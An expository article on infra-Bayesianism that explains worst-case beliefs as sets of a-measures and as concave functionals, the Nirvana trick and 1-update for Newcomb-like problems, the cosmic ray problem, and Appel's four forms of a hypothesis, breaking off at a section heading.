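# Equivalent Representations of Infra-Bayesian Beliefs

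## August 2020: beliefs as sets of measures and as worst-case expectations

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for learning and making decisions when an agent cannot describe its surroundings exactly. A Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and ranks actions by expected utility. An infra-Bayesian agent's belief is looser. In the simplest case it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent ranks each action by its lowest expected utility across the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the framework in August 2020.

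An infra-Bayesian belief can be written as a set of measures or as a function that takes any utility function and returns a worst-case value. A belief about an agent acting over time can be written in four more ways, which Appel laid out in April 2021. Those four forms all rely on the earlier equivalence between sets and functions.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over a collection of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. If the true environment is in the collection, which learning theorists call the realizable case, theorems guarantee that the learner's predictions converge to what actually happens. Kosoy told Daniel Filan, host of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, in March 2021 that these guarantees no longer hold if the true environment is not in the collection. Some still hold if the environment is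 ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stationary distribution. Kosoy thought this was little help, because physical systems settle at thermodynamic equilibrium and everything interesting happens before that.

An agent in the real world will normally have a prior that leaves out the true hypothesis, because it can only use hypotheses it has the resources to compute, while the world contains the agent itself and perhaps more complex agents. It is also easy to construct a sequence of bits that a learner with any given prior predicts badly. If each bit is 1 exactly when the learner gives 1 a probability below one half, the learner never assigns a probability above one half to the bit that occurs.

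Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Take an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0. Filan asked why a Bayesian could not simply average over that set. According to Kosoy, any average is itself a single distribution, which assigns definite odds to the odd-numbered bits. Because the agent's computing power is limited, averaging commits it to a "dogmatic belief" that the whole world is computationally simple. An agent that keeps the set can learn and exploit the pattern in the even-numbered bits without betting on the odd-numbered ones.

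One reader of the 2020 posts suspected that judging a set by its best member would work as well as judging it by its worst. Kosoy answered that only worst-case reasoning guarantees that the agent gets at least the value it computed, whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

The agent also has an ordinary prior over its sets, which makes this worst-case reasoning much less paranoid than it sounds. Appel's example was an agent that gives 95% probability to a normal gambling game and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything might happen, including a fatal meteor. Every action has the same worst case under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis adds the same constant to every action's score, and the agent's choice depends only on the game. If the agent instead had both possibilities in one set, without assigning them probabilities, it would plan for the meteor.

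Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time of the interview. Appel posts as Diffractor. Their sequence, *Infra-Bayesianism*, began appearing on 26 August 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research, and its sister site LessWrong. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and with fleshing out the proof sketches. Kosoy and Appel have since added a notice that the notation is obsolete. They now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses only sets of ordinary distributions until its fifth and last part.

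### Measures with a constant attached

Sets of distributions are slightly too simple, so the 2020 posts define beliefs using a more general object. Let X be the space of possible outcomes (two outcomes are enough for now), and let f be a utility function that gives each outcome a number. An *a-measure* is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure on X and b ≥ 0 is an amount of utility the agent is guaranteed whatever happens. The measure m gives outcomes non-negative weights that need not add up to 1. The agent needs b when it updates on an observation, to keep track of the utility it expected in the cases the observation rules out.

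Write m(f) for the integral of f against m, which for finitely many outcomes is just the sum of weight times utility. A set Ψ of a-measures then gives f the worst-case expectation

E_Ψ(f) = inf over (m, b) in Ψ of m(f) + b.

Different sets can have the same worst-case expectations. Suppose Ψ contains two distributions, both with b = 0. Adding a mixture of the two doesn't change the expectations, because the mixture's value is never below the lower of theirs. Adding limit points doesn't change them either, although the infimum may become a minimum. Adding a copy of an existing a-measure with a larger b also leaves the expectations the same, so none of these additions can affect a decision.

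Diffractor and Vanessa wanted such "secretly equivalent" sets to count as one hypothesis. They add every a-measure that leaves all the expectations unchanged, and use the resulting largest set to represent the whole class. Two different largest sets give different expectations for at least one utility function. Any member of the class will do for informal reasoning, and a set of two points is often easier to think about than the largest set equivalent to it.

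### The same belief as a functional

Now forget the set and keep only the function ψ that takes each f to its worst-case expectation. This is the *expectation functional*. If the total weight of the measures in the set has an upper bound, and X is compact, ψ always has four properties:

- It is Lipschitz: for some constant λ, |ψ(f) − ψ(f′)| ≤ λ · sup|f − f′|.
- It is concave: ψ(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ pψ(f) + (1 − p)ψ(f′) for p between 0 and 1.
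- It is monotone: if f′ ≥ f everywhere, then ψ(f′) ≥ ψ(f).
- It is weakly normalised: ψ(0) ≥ 0.

An *inframeasure* is a functional with these properties or, equivalently, the largest set that corresponds to it. It is an *infradistribution* if ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1 as well, where 0 and 1 are constant utility functions. An ordinary probability distribution meets all these conditions and is also linear. In this picture, infra-Bayesianism generalizes probability theory by weakening linearity to concavity.

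The word "equally" needs a theorem behind it, the Legendre–Fenchel duality. It gives a formula for each direction:

- From set to functional: ψ(f) = inf over (m, b) in Ψ of m(f) + b.
- From functional to set: Ψ = all (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ ψ(f) for every f.

Going there and back, from either side, returns exactly the object one started with.

To see why, treat each a-measure as the function m(f) + b. This function is linear in f plus a constant, so its graph is a hyperplane. The lower boundary of any family of hyperplanes is concave, which gives the first direction. For the second, take a concave continuous ψ and a point f. By the supporting-hyperplane theorem, some hyperplane touches the graph of ψ at f and lies on or above it everywhere else. On a compact space, such a hyperplane always has the form m(f) + b, where m might have negative weights.

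The weights cannot be negative because ψ is monotone. If the sheet sloped downward as utilities rose, it would eventually pass below ψ, which never falls. The term b cannot be negative either, because it is the sheet's height at f = 0, which is at least ψ(0) ≥ 0. So the sheet is an a-measure in Ψ, and the infimum at f is ψ(f).

Suppose instead that we start from a largest set, and that (m, b) lies outside it. Some hyperplane separates (m, b) from the set, and it corresponds to a utility function for which (m, b) scores lower than everything in the set. The inequality in the second formula therefore excludes (m, b).

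"Far enough" assumes that utilities can be any real number. The August 2020 proof restricted them to [0,1], and for that range Appel and Kosoy allowed measures with negative weights, provided b is at least as large as the negative part. Such measures do not appear in the finished results. A sequel proved the duality again for bounded real-valued utilities and for many non-compact spaces, adding a technical condition to compensate for the lack of compactness. Appel's April 2021 post recaps the theorem as an established result.

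The underlying mathematics is much older. In *Enrichment and the Legendre-Fenchel Transform II*, Willerton (2014) describes the transform as a bijection between the convex functions on a vector space and those on its dual (textbook statements also require the functions to be closed). Negating a concave functional gives a convex one, and the signed measures on a compact space form the dual of the space of continuous functions on it.

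Appel found that moving to functionals turned pages of proof into lines, though the sets remained better for intuition.

### Two outcomes, worked through

Suppose there are two outcomes, and the agent knows only that the first has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Write f₁ and f₂ for their utilities. Expected utility changes linearly with the probability, so the worst case is always at one end of the interval:

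ψ(f) = min(0.2f₁ + 0.8f₂, 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂).

The bet f = (1, 0), which pays 1 on the first outcome and nothing on the second, is worth 0.2, and so is the opposite bet, (0, 1). An even mixture of the two, (0.5, 0.5), pays 0.5 on either outcome, so it is worth 0.5. Concavity guarantees only that the mixture is worth at least the average of the two bets, 0.2. It is worth more here because a different probability is worst for each bet, and the mixture is exposed to neither. When the same probability is worst for both bets, the mixture is worth exactly the average. For example, (1, 0) is worth 0.2 and (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.44, and their even mixture, (0.8, 0.2), is worth 0.32.

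We can recover the set from the formula with a few test functions. Let m have weights m₁ and m₂, and let utilities be any real numbers. For a constant utility c, the condition is (m₁ + m₂)c + b ≥ c. This must hold for arbitrarily large positive and negative c, so m₁ + m₂ = 1. For f = (t, 0) with t > 0, the condition is m₁t + b ≥ 0.2t, and letting t grow gives m₁ ≥ 0.2. Similarly, m₂ ≥ 0.2. This leaves the original interval of probabilities, with every b ≥ 0 allowed.

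This infradistribution is *crisp*, meaning that one can write it as a set of ordinary probability distributions. In terms of the functional ψ, crispness means that ψ(c + af) = c + aψ(f) for every constant c and every a ≥ 0, so doubling the stakes of a bet doubles its value. If an agent with a crisp belief and utility linear in money is offered a single bet, it does best to stake either everything it can or nothing.

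Kosoy gave an example where that fails. The set contains one measure that puts weight 3 on outcome 0 and another that puts weight 1 on outcome 1, both with b = 0. An agent with half a dollar can bet any part of it at even odds. If it stakes x on outcome 1, the two measures give 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x. The smaller of these is largest at x = 0.25, so the agent bets 25 cents and values its position at 0.75.

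### Order, contradiction and total ignorance

The sets have a natural order by inclusion. A larger set offers more candidates for the worst case, so it has lower expectations.

| | As sets | As functionals |
|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ is below ψ₂ | Ψ₁ ⊆ Ψ₂ | ψ₁(f) ≥ ψ₂(f) for every f |
| Union | closed convex hull of Ψ₁ ∪ Ψ₂ | min(ψ₁(f), ψ₂(f)) |
| Intersection | Ψ₁ ∩ Ψ₂ | least concave monotone functional at or above both |
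| Top, ⊤ (crisp case) | generated by all probability distributions | inf f |
| Bottom, ⊥, for real utilities | the empty set | ∞ |
| Bottom, ⊥, for utilities in [0,1] | generated by the a-measure (0, 1) | 1 |

The choice of the largest set matters when we intersect beliefs. Suppose one agent's belief contains only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 for the first outcome, and another's contains only 0.5. These two sets have no element in common. But the largest set with the same worst-case expectations as the first agent's set also contains 0.5, so the beliefs are compatible and their intersection is the second agent's belief.

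⊤ represents total uncertainty. With two outcomes it returns min(f₁, f₂), since the worst outcome might be certain. ⊥ represents contradiction and returns the highest possible value. For example, one belief might put the probability of the first outcome between 0.2 and 0.3, while another puts it between 0.6 and 0.7. For any t > 0, the first belief assigns the utility function (−t/2, t/2) a value of 0.2t, and the second assigns (t/2, −t/2) a value of 0.1t. The even mixture of these functions is the constant 0. A concave functional at or above both beliefs must therefore give 0 a value of at least 0.15t for every t, so that value cannot be finite. In the set representation, ⊥ is the empty set, and the infimum over an empty set is ∞.

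This argument fails when utilities are confined to [0,1], because the a-measure with zero weight everywhere and b = 1 gives every f the value 1. No infradistribution gives a higher value, so (0, 1) belongs to every largest set and to every intersection of them. The two incompatible beliefs above also share other a-measures, such as the one with weight 0.6 on the first outcome, weight 0.7 on the second and b = 0. Their intersection still gives the constant 0 the value 0, so on this range two beliefs can conflict without producing ⊥. On either range, ⊥ is an inframeasure in an extended sense but never an infradistribution, because it fails ψ(0) = 0.

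### What was already known, and what b adds

The crisp case was known long before 2020. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) studies coherent lower previsions. A coherent lower prevision assigns each function f a value that is at least the minimum of f and scales with f, and it assigns a sum of two functions at least the sum of their values. Each one is the minimum over a set of linear expectations. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's "Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior" (1989) showed that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised its minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of priors. Hable's Munich thesis (2008) applied coherent lower previsions to statistical decision problems.

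Kosoy acknowledged the debt to imprecise probability in the interview with Filan, but admitted having read little of it when the idea came. Others have since applied sets of distributions to learning theory in a separate line of work. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses them to model training data whose source varies, and derives error bounds with and without realizability.

What goes beyond this tradition is the freedom in the total weight of m and in b. A small example isolates b. Let the set contain a fair coin with b = 0, and certainty of the second outcome with b = 0.2, so that

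ψ(f) = min(0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, f₂ + 0.2).

The bet (0.2, 0) is worth 0.1, as it would be under the fair coin. The bets (0.4, 0) and (1, 0) are both worth 0.2. At low stakes the agent values these bets as if the coin were fair, but winnings above 0.4 on the first outcome add nothing, because the other possibility has become the worst case. No set of plain probability distributions behaves like this. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) had already proposed something similar in economics, called variational preferences, which attach a penalty to each prior. Appel and Kosoy claimed that using the extra data to make updating consistent was new, as was the link to reinforcement learning.

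A reader of the 2020 posts was uneasy about such beliefs. Believing in a crisp set means believing that the true distribution is inside it, but it was unclear what fact about the world would make b equal to 0.2. Kosoy replied by interpreting a non-crisp infradistribution as a fuzzy property, with a guarantee that varies with the true distribution. In the example, an agent that chooses f can expect at least ψ(f) if the coin is fair, and at least ψ(f) − 0.2 if the second outcome is certain. This explains what b means. The b terms themselves come from updating, and an agent that begins with a crisp belief can acquire them from its observations.

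## Beliefs about policies in 2020, and the updating rule that simplified them

An agent's actions affect what happens to it, so it needs a belief for each way it might behave. Appel and Kosoy built such beliefs in a post on belief functions and decision theory, the third in their August 2020 sequence. The agent in that post alternates between acting and observing, and each outcome is a history, or sequence of actions and observations. A *policy* is a deterministic rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible past.

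### Belief functions and the Isomorphism Theorem

A set of environments could represent the agent's belief. Each environment gives probabilities for the next observation after every history that ends in an action. Diffractor and Vanessa found that such sets contain redundant information. Suppose the agent takes one action, 0 or 1, and then sees one observation, 0 or 1. Its set contains an environment that always returns 0 and another that always returns 1. No policy can reveal whether the set also contains a third environment that copies the action. If the agent takes action 0, it sees 0, as in the first environment, and if it takes action 1, it sees 1, as in the second.

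Appel and Kosoy therefore worked with a *belief function* Θ, which assigns each policy a set of a-measures over the histories the policy can produce. The two sets of environments above have the same belief function.

In the 2020 version, Θ also applied to partial policies, which leave the agent's behaviour undefined after some pasts. A partial policy that stops everywhere after some finite time is a *stub*. These extra values of Θ have to agree with one another, and there are two ways to fill them in:

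- From full policies: take every full policy that extends the partial one, cut its histories off where the partial policy stops, and form the closed convex hull of all the resulting a-measures.
- From stubs: accept an a-measure over long histories exactly when each of its truncations belongs to the set for the matching stub.

The Isomorphism Theorem states that either kind of data determines the whole belief function, provided the data meet suitable versions of the post's other conditions. One of these, continuity, requires that a change of policy in the very distant future make little difference now. This holds for a predictor that rewards the agent for its behaviour over the next hundred rounds. It fails if the predictor pays today only when the agent will never take a certain action, because taking it even once, in round one million, would change today's payment.

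### Nirvana as an added outcome

Predictors like this were a large part of the motivation. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a prize worth 0.9 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A second box always holds 0.1, and the agent may take one box or both. The closed box's contents depend on the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to actions the agent has already taken.

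Appel and Kosoy replaced the predictor with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy. Each environment has its policy hard-coded as the prediction. If the agent departs from the hard-coded policy, it observes *Nirvana*, an observation that ends the history and counts as infinite reward.

| | One box hard-coded | Both boxes hard-coded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.9 | Nirvana | 0.9 |
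| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The worst case is always the environment with the correct prediction, so the agent takes one box. A reader of the introduction asked whether the trick works only with worst-case reasoning. Appel answered that an agent assuming the best case would need the opposite trick, a hell for mispredicted agents.

The trick also explains why policies are deterministic. An agent that randomised would have some chance of contradicting every hard-coded policy, and so could expect infinite reward whatever it did. Diffractor and Vanessa also avoided randomising because it assumes the agent has a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or influence. A deterministic agent that needs random bits can choose to consult a random number generator in the environment, which may turn out to be biased or missing.

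Infinite reward matters when the agent has only a small chance of exposing a false prediction. Suppose the first box is transparent, and the predictor fills it if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. The predictor errs 1% of the time. The agent takes one box if the first is full and both if it is empty. If the environment has this policy hard-coded, the agent's expected utility is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. If the environment has "always take both" hard-coded instead, the agent finds an empty box 99% of the time and takes both, which matches the hard-coded policy. In the remaining 1%, it finds a full box, takes only that one, and reaches Nirvana. If Nirvana were worth 1, the expected utility in this environment would be 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109, so the false prediction would be the worst case. With infinite reward, the 1% chance of Nirvana makes the expected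 utility infinite, so the false prediction can't be the worst case.

Even infinite reward fails with a perfect predictor, because the agent has no chance of seeing the full box. Appel and Kosoy fixed this by letting an observation have an infinitely small but non-zero probability. One can also keep the belief function and give up the set of environments behind it.

They could then prove that their agent matches updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. If their agent faces a single policy-dependent environment, it chooses exactly the policies that are best under this theory. If it faces a set of such environments that meets a shared continuity condition, it chooses the policies with the best worst case.

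The resulting definition had nine conditions, plus one more for some classes of belief function. Mixing hypotheses into a prior broke a condition when Nirvana was present, so one had to remove Nirvana, mix, and put it back. In April 2021 Appel called the post "somewhat embarrassing" and blamed the rush to write it up. Appel gave three reasons why the theory could now be simpler. First, by the Isomorphism Theorem, it is enough to define Θ on full policies. Second, the move from sets to expectation functionals had shortened both the definitions and the proofs. Third, and most important to Appel, the old post had mismatched infinite reward with utilities confined to [0,1], where contradiction, ⊥, is worth only 1. Nobody had yet seen that Nirvana and ⊥ were connected, so Nirvana needed its own rules. The connection comes from the way these beliefs update.

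### Updating when the excluded outcomes still count

Diffractor and Vanessa motivated their updating rule with an example about a coin flip. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. It assigns no probabilities to the environments. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says, and the reward after heads is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

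Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so suppose the agent will do that. If it also says "tails" on heads, its expected utility is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "heads" on heads, the figures are 1 and 0.25. The worst case is 0.5 for saying "tails" on heads and 0.25 for saying "heads", so before the toss the agent plans to say "tails".

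Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that forgets the other branch considers one environment that gives a reward of 1 for "heads" and another that gives a reward of 1 for "tails", so it is indifferent between them. To stick to its plan, it must remember that the tails branch contributed 0.5 in COPY and only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Those numbers are the b terms of its updated a-measures.

The general rule needs an event and a utility function g for the outcomes outside it. Write L for the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. The *raw update* of ψ is the functional

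f ↦ ψ(Lf + (1 − L)g).

To value f after the update, the agent applies its old belief to a function that equals f inside the event and g outside it. The same operation on a set takes each a-measure (m, b) to

(m restricted to L, b + the value of g under the part of m outside L).

The rule omits the usual final step of scaling the probabilities back up to 1. A Bayesian can also omit this step without changing any decision, because rescaling multiplies every expectation by the same factor. For example, suppose two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, and the observation has probability 0.2 under one and 0.8 under the other. Without rescaling, their weights become 0.1 and 0.4, which are already in the correct ratio of 1 to 4. Appel preferred the unscaled version because translating between forms of a hypothesis involves updating one belief on several overlapping events and taking the union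 of the results. If each result were rescaled by its own factor, they could not be combined correctly.

When the agent updates on an ordinary observation, g has to be its real utility in the branches it did not reach, as in the coin example. Appel treated updates on the agent's own action or policy differently. Once the agent has decided what to do, it stops caring what would have happened otherwise, so g should be a constant. On the range [0,1], the obvious candidates are 0 and 1.

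Take the belief from the earlier two-outcome example, ψ(f) = min(0.2f₁ + 0.8f₂, 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂), and update on the first outcome. The update replaces f₂ with g:

- With g = 0, the result is min(0.2f₁, 0.8f₁) = 0.2f₁.
- With g = 1, the result is min(0.2f₁ + 0.8, 0.8f₁ + 0.2) = 0.8f₁ + 0.2.

The 0-update's answer comes from the distribution that gave the observed outcome a probability of 0.2, and the 1-update's answer comes from the one that gave it 0.8. An agent should give more weight to the distribution that better predicted the outcome, so the 1-update is the better rule.

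With only one outcome left, the two results rank utilities identically. Decisions can differ if the first outcome is split into two versions, A, which occurs under the 0.2 distribution, and B, which occurs under the 0.8 distribution. The agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 on A and 0.5 on B and a bet that pays 0.5 on A and 1 on B. After a 0-update the bets are worth 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent prefers the first. After a 1-update they are worth 0.6 and 0.9, so it prefers the second, which favours B, the version that the observation supports. Rescaling would not change either preference.

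The 1-update can also turn a crisp belief into one that is not crisp. The result 0.8f₁ + 0.2 gives the constant 0 a value of 0.2, whereas any set of probability distributions would give it 0. In this case, subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 leaves f₁, which is crisp. In the version with A and B, the same rescaling gives min(0.25f_A + 0.75, f_B), which is still not crisp. Under a crisp belief, doubling a bet's stakes doubles its value, but here a bet that pays nothing on A and 0.5 on B is worth 0.5, and doubling the stakes raises its value only to 0.75.

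### Excluded outcomes as contradictions

According to Appel's Proposition 1, the 1-update of ψ is exactly the result of passing ψ through an infrakernel K, which assigns an inframeasure to each outcome. K(x) is certainty of x if the outcome x is inside the event, and ⊥ if x is outside it, since the agent has then learned that x did not happen.

The proof is short. Passing ψ through K means valuing f by ψ(x ↦ K(x)(f)), where K(x)(f) is the value of f given x. Inside the event, K(x)(f) = f(x), because x is certain. Outside it, K(x) is ⊥, which gives every utility function the value 1. The function inside ψ is therefore f on the event and 1 elsewhere, or Lf + (1 − L), so the result is ψ(Lf + (1 − L)), the 1-update of ψ. This function is usually discontinuous at the edge of the event, while the theory defines expectations for continuous functions. The 1-update is still defined for closed events,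 because an earlier result of Appel's extends the expectations uniquely to such functions.

Newcomb's problem no longer needs an extra outcome. Suppose the belief contains two probability distributions, each certain of one outcome. In the first, the agent takes one box and gets 0.9. In the second, it takes both and gets 0.1. Updating on "I take one box" leaves the first worth 0.9 and makes the second a contradiction, which is worth 1, so the worst case is 0.9. Updating on "I take both" gives 1 and 0.1, so the worst case is 0.1. These four values match the Nirvana table, with 1 in place of infinity. The reward for defying a prediction comes from treating the agent's own action as information. In a later comment on the introduction, Appel recalled Nirvana as a "weird hack that happens to work" and said that it now follows from the mathematics.

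If utilities can be any real number, ⊥ is worth infinity, and the same definition gives the *∞-update*, which discards every a-measure with any weight outside the event. In the 0.2/0.8 example, every distribution gives the second outcome some probability, so updating on the first discards them all. This leaves the set empty, so every bet is worth infinity. The 1-update would have kept both distributions and weighted them by how well they predicted the outcome.

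### The Cosmic Ray problem

Appel tested the 1-update on a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which values each action by the agent's expected utility given that it takes that action. An agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Occasionally a cosmic ray flips its action and damages its later decisions, which gives a utility of 0. The agent is 99.9% sure it will go left, and if it does go right, a ray is almost certainly the reason. The expected utility of going right is therefore near 0, so the agent goes left, which confirms the belief that led to that choice.

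Appel wrote the agent's belief in three ways and applied the 1-update to each action in turn.

| Belief | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution: 0.999 left, 0.001 right with a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| Two certainties: left; right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | left |
| Two distributions: 0.999 left and 0.001 right with a ray; 0.999 right and 0.001 left with a ray | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | right |

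In the first row, left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006. Right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, where the added 0.999 is the probability that the agent goes left. In general, if an action has probability p and expected utility v given that it is taken, its value under the 1-update is pv + (1 − p). For a fixed action, the constant 1 − p doesn't affect which bet is best. But comparing two actions means comparing two different updates, and the less probable action gets the larger constant. An agent that is nearly sure it will not do something therefore tends to favour doing it. Decision theorists call acting against a prediction of oneself *diagonalisation*.

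Going right is the intended answer to the puzzle, but the first belief leads to it for a bad reason. The belief contains no case of going right without a ray, so the 0.5 is never used, and the agent would go right even if the path were worth nothing. Appel saw this danger and gave the example of an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it is sure it won't. Suppose the agent gives launching a probability of 0.001 and a utility of 0, and gives peace a utility of u. Launching is then worth 0.999 and holding back is worth 0.999u + 0.001, so the agent launches unless u is above roughly 0.999.

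Including a distribution for each action fixes this, as in the second and third rows. The bonus for an improbable action remains only if every distribution in the set makes the action improbable. A distribution that makes the action likely has a small constant and usually sets the worst case. But one that makes the action less likely can still set the worst case if its utility is low enough. For example, a distribution that makes the action certain, with utility 0.8, gives 0.8. One that makes its probability 0.3, with utility 0.1, gives 0.03 + 0.7 = 0.73, so the agent uses 0.73.

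A prior over several hypotheses gives some further protection. Suppose a hypothesis with prior weight 0.1 rules an action out, while the hypotheses with the remaining 0.9 allow for the agent taking it with certainty and getting 0. The action is then worth only 0.1, so the agent has little reason to take it. Under the ∞-update, that one hypothesis would make the action worth infinity. The ∞-update also fails on the first and third beliefs in the table, since neither contains a distribution that makes an action certain. Left and right are then both worth infinity, so the agent has no reason to choose one over the other.

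Two older proposals also diagonalise. An agent using modal decision theory searches for proofs. If it proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action, because assuming that it acts then leads to a contradiction, from which it can derive the highest utility. An agent using logical-inductor decision theory assigns probabilities to logical statements. It takes each action at random with a small probability, so that it never has to condition on something impossible. Both agents react only to actions that are impossible or extremely improbable, whereas the bonus from a 1-update grows smoothly as the action becomes less likely.

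Appel also gave a reason for leaving the agent so uncertain about its own action. The agent can read its prediction of its own action and then do something else, so it behaves like an adversary with slightly more computing power than the part of it that forms beliefs. Worst-case uncertainty was designed to handle such adversaries.

Appel wrote that the problem "gets dissolved". The trap in the original puzzle does disappear, because an action with probability p under a single distribution is worth at least 1 − p, so it can't look bad merely because it is unlikely. But the three beliefs lead to different choices, and the updating rule does not determine which one the agent should hold. In the world the second belief describes, going right brings on the ray, while in the third, rays are rare whichever way the agent means to go. The third belief gives the right answer because someone has already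 written into it what would happen if the agent meant to go right, and critics said evidential decision theory lacked this information.

A similar dispute had arisen in the comments on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post arguing that an agent can be made to lose money if the value it expects an action to cause differs from the value it expects given that it takes the action. Appel offered the cosmic ray as a counterexample, with utilities of 0 for left, −10 for right and −1000 for a ray. Going right then causes a loss of 10, but conditional on going right, the agent expects to lose 1010. One commenter replied that the agent's model of the world was wrong, since the agent was confident it would go left and then went right. The same diagnosis applies to the first row of the table.

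The 2020 post had conceded that its treatment of such problems was "cheating, in a sense", because it assumed the agent already held the right hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy were more interested in whether an agent could learn that hypothesis, and the cosmic ray example shows why. An agent that holds the second belief, but lives in the world the third describes, will always intend to go left. It will go right only when a ray has struck, so everything it sees will be consistent with its belief that going right causes a ray to strike.

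## April 2021: four forms of a hypothesis and the theorems that connect them

The three cosmic-ray beliefs describe a world that already includes the agent's action, and the agent evaluates an action by updating on it. A belief function instead takes a policy as input and returns a belief about what follows. In an April 2021 post, Appel treats these as two of four forms of a hypothesis and proves when converting between the forms loses nothing.

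A *first-person* hypothesis takes the agent's action or policy as an input, and a *third-person* one does not. A *static* hypothesis describes whole histories, while a *dynamic* one gives a starting state and a rule for the next step. The symbols A and O denote the finite sets of actions and observations, H the set of infinite histories, Π the set of policies and S a set of states.

| | Static | Dynamic |
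|---|---|---|
| Third-person | an infradistribution over infinite sequences of states | an infradistribution over S, and an infrakernel from S to S |
| First-person | a belief function Θ, which is an infrakernel from Π to H | an infradistribution over S, and an infrakernel from S × A to O × S |

The third-person dynamic form generalises a Markov chain. The first-person dynamic form, an *infra-POMDP*, generalises the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard reinforcement learning model in which each action changes a hidden state and the agent sees only an observation.

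### The operations behind the conversions

Besides updating, the conversions need three operations, which are simplest as formulas for expectation functionals:

- The *pushforward* carries a belief ψ about X along a function g from X to Y. It values f by ψ(f∘g). If g merely forgets a coordinate, the pushforward is called a projection.
- The *pullback* goes the other way, from a belief ψ about Y to the least informative belief about X that is consistent with it. It values f by ψ(y ↦ inf of f(x) over all x with g(x) = y).
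- The *semidirect product* ψ⋉K combines a belief about X with an infrakernel K from X to Y. It values f by ψ(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

As an example of a pullback, suppose rain and a sprinkler both make the ground wet, and the ground is wet with probability 0.5. The pulled-back belief assigns f the value 0.5·min(f(rain), f(sprinkler)) + 0.5·f(dry), because nothing is known about why the ground is wet. Appel's example of a semidirect product combines a belief about a person's income with a rule that gives a belief about house size for each income, producing a joint belief about income and house size.

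Repeating the semidirect product forever turns a rule for the next step into a belief about whole histories. This doesn't always work, so Appel defined a *regular* infrakernel K by four conditions:

- K(x)(f) is lower semicontinuous in x, which means that its value at a limit point is never above the values approaching it.
- |K(x)(f) − K(x)(f′)| ≤ sup|f − f′|. Lipschitz constants multiply when one composes infrakernels, so any bound above 1 could grow without limit.
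- K(x)(c) ≥ c for every constant c. Ordinary probability distributions satisfy this with equality, and ⊥ satisfies it too.
- A technical condition holds on non-compact spaces.

Theorem 1 states that any sequence of regular infrakernels has a well-defined infinite composition, which is itself regular.

### Eight conversions around a square

Place the four forms at the corners of a square, as in the table above. Each side then has a conversion in either direction.

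| From | To | Method |
|---|---|---|
| third-person static | first-person static | update on the policy, then read off the actions and observations |
| first-person static | third-person static | for each policy, pull its belief about histories back to world states, then take the union over policies |
| third-person dynamic | third-person static | apply the transition rule forever |
| third-person static | third-person dynamic | make the whole future part of the starting state, and reveal one step at a time |
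| third-person dynamic | first-person dynamic | take one step, update on the action, and keep the observation and new state |
| first-person dynamic | third-person dynamic | combine the transition rule with total uncertainty, ⊤, about the next action |
| first-person dynamic | first-person static | let the policy play against the transition rule forever, and keep the actions and observations |
| first-person static | first-person dynamic | put all the uncertainty into a starting state that settles how the future unfolds |

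Going from static to dynamic is more awkward than the reverse. Appel did not know a general way to recover a transition rule for a given set of states. The solution in the table, which Appel called a bit of a cheat, treats the future as a destiny that the agent has yet to see. Updating on a policy also requires a way to tell from the state which policy the agent has. Appel's theorems avoid both difficulties by building states out of policies, histories or environments.

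The square *commutes* if every route from one corner to another gives the same result. Appel first proves that each of the four sides is reversible, then that both routes from the belief function to the third-person dynamic form agree, so a trip around the square always returns the original hypothesis.

A belief function now needs only five conditions:

- The inframeasures Θ(π) share a finite Lipschitz bound.
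- For each continuous bounded utility function U, Θ(π)(U) is lower semicontinuous in π. In terms of sets, the belief can become less informative at a limit of policies, but not more.
- The infimum of Θ(π)(0) over all policies is 0, and the infimum of Θ(π)(1) is 1.
- Θ(π) ignores differences between utility functions on histories that π cannot produce.
- Every Θ(π) gives the same value to the constant ∞.

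Appel had no clear interpretation of the last condition. It matters only when utilities are unbounded. On the range [0,1], the corresponding condition concerns the constant 1 and follows from the third condition, because no Θ(π)(1) can exceed 1.

### Three classes and their states

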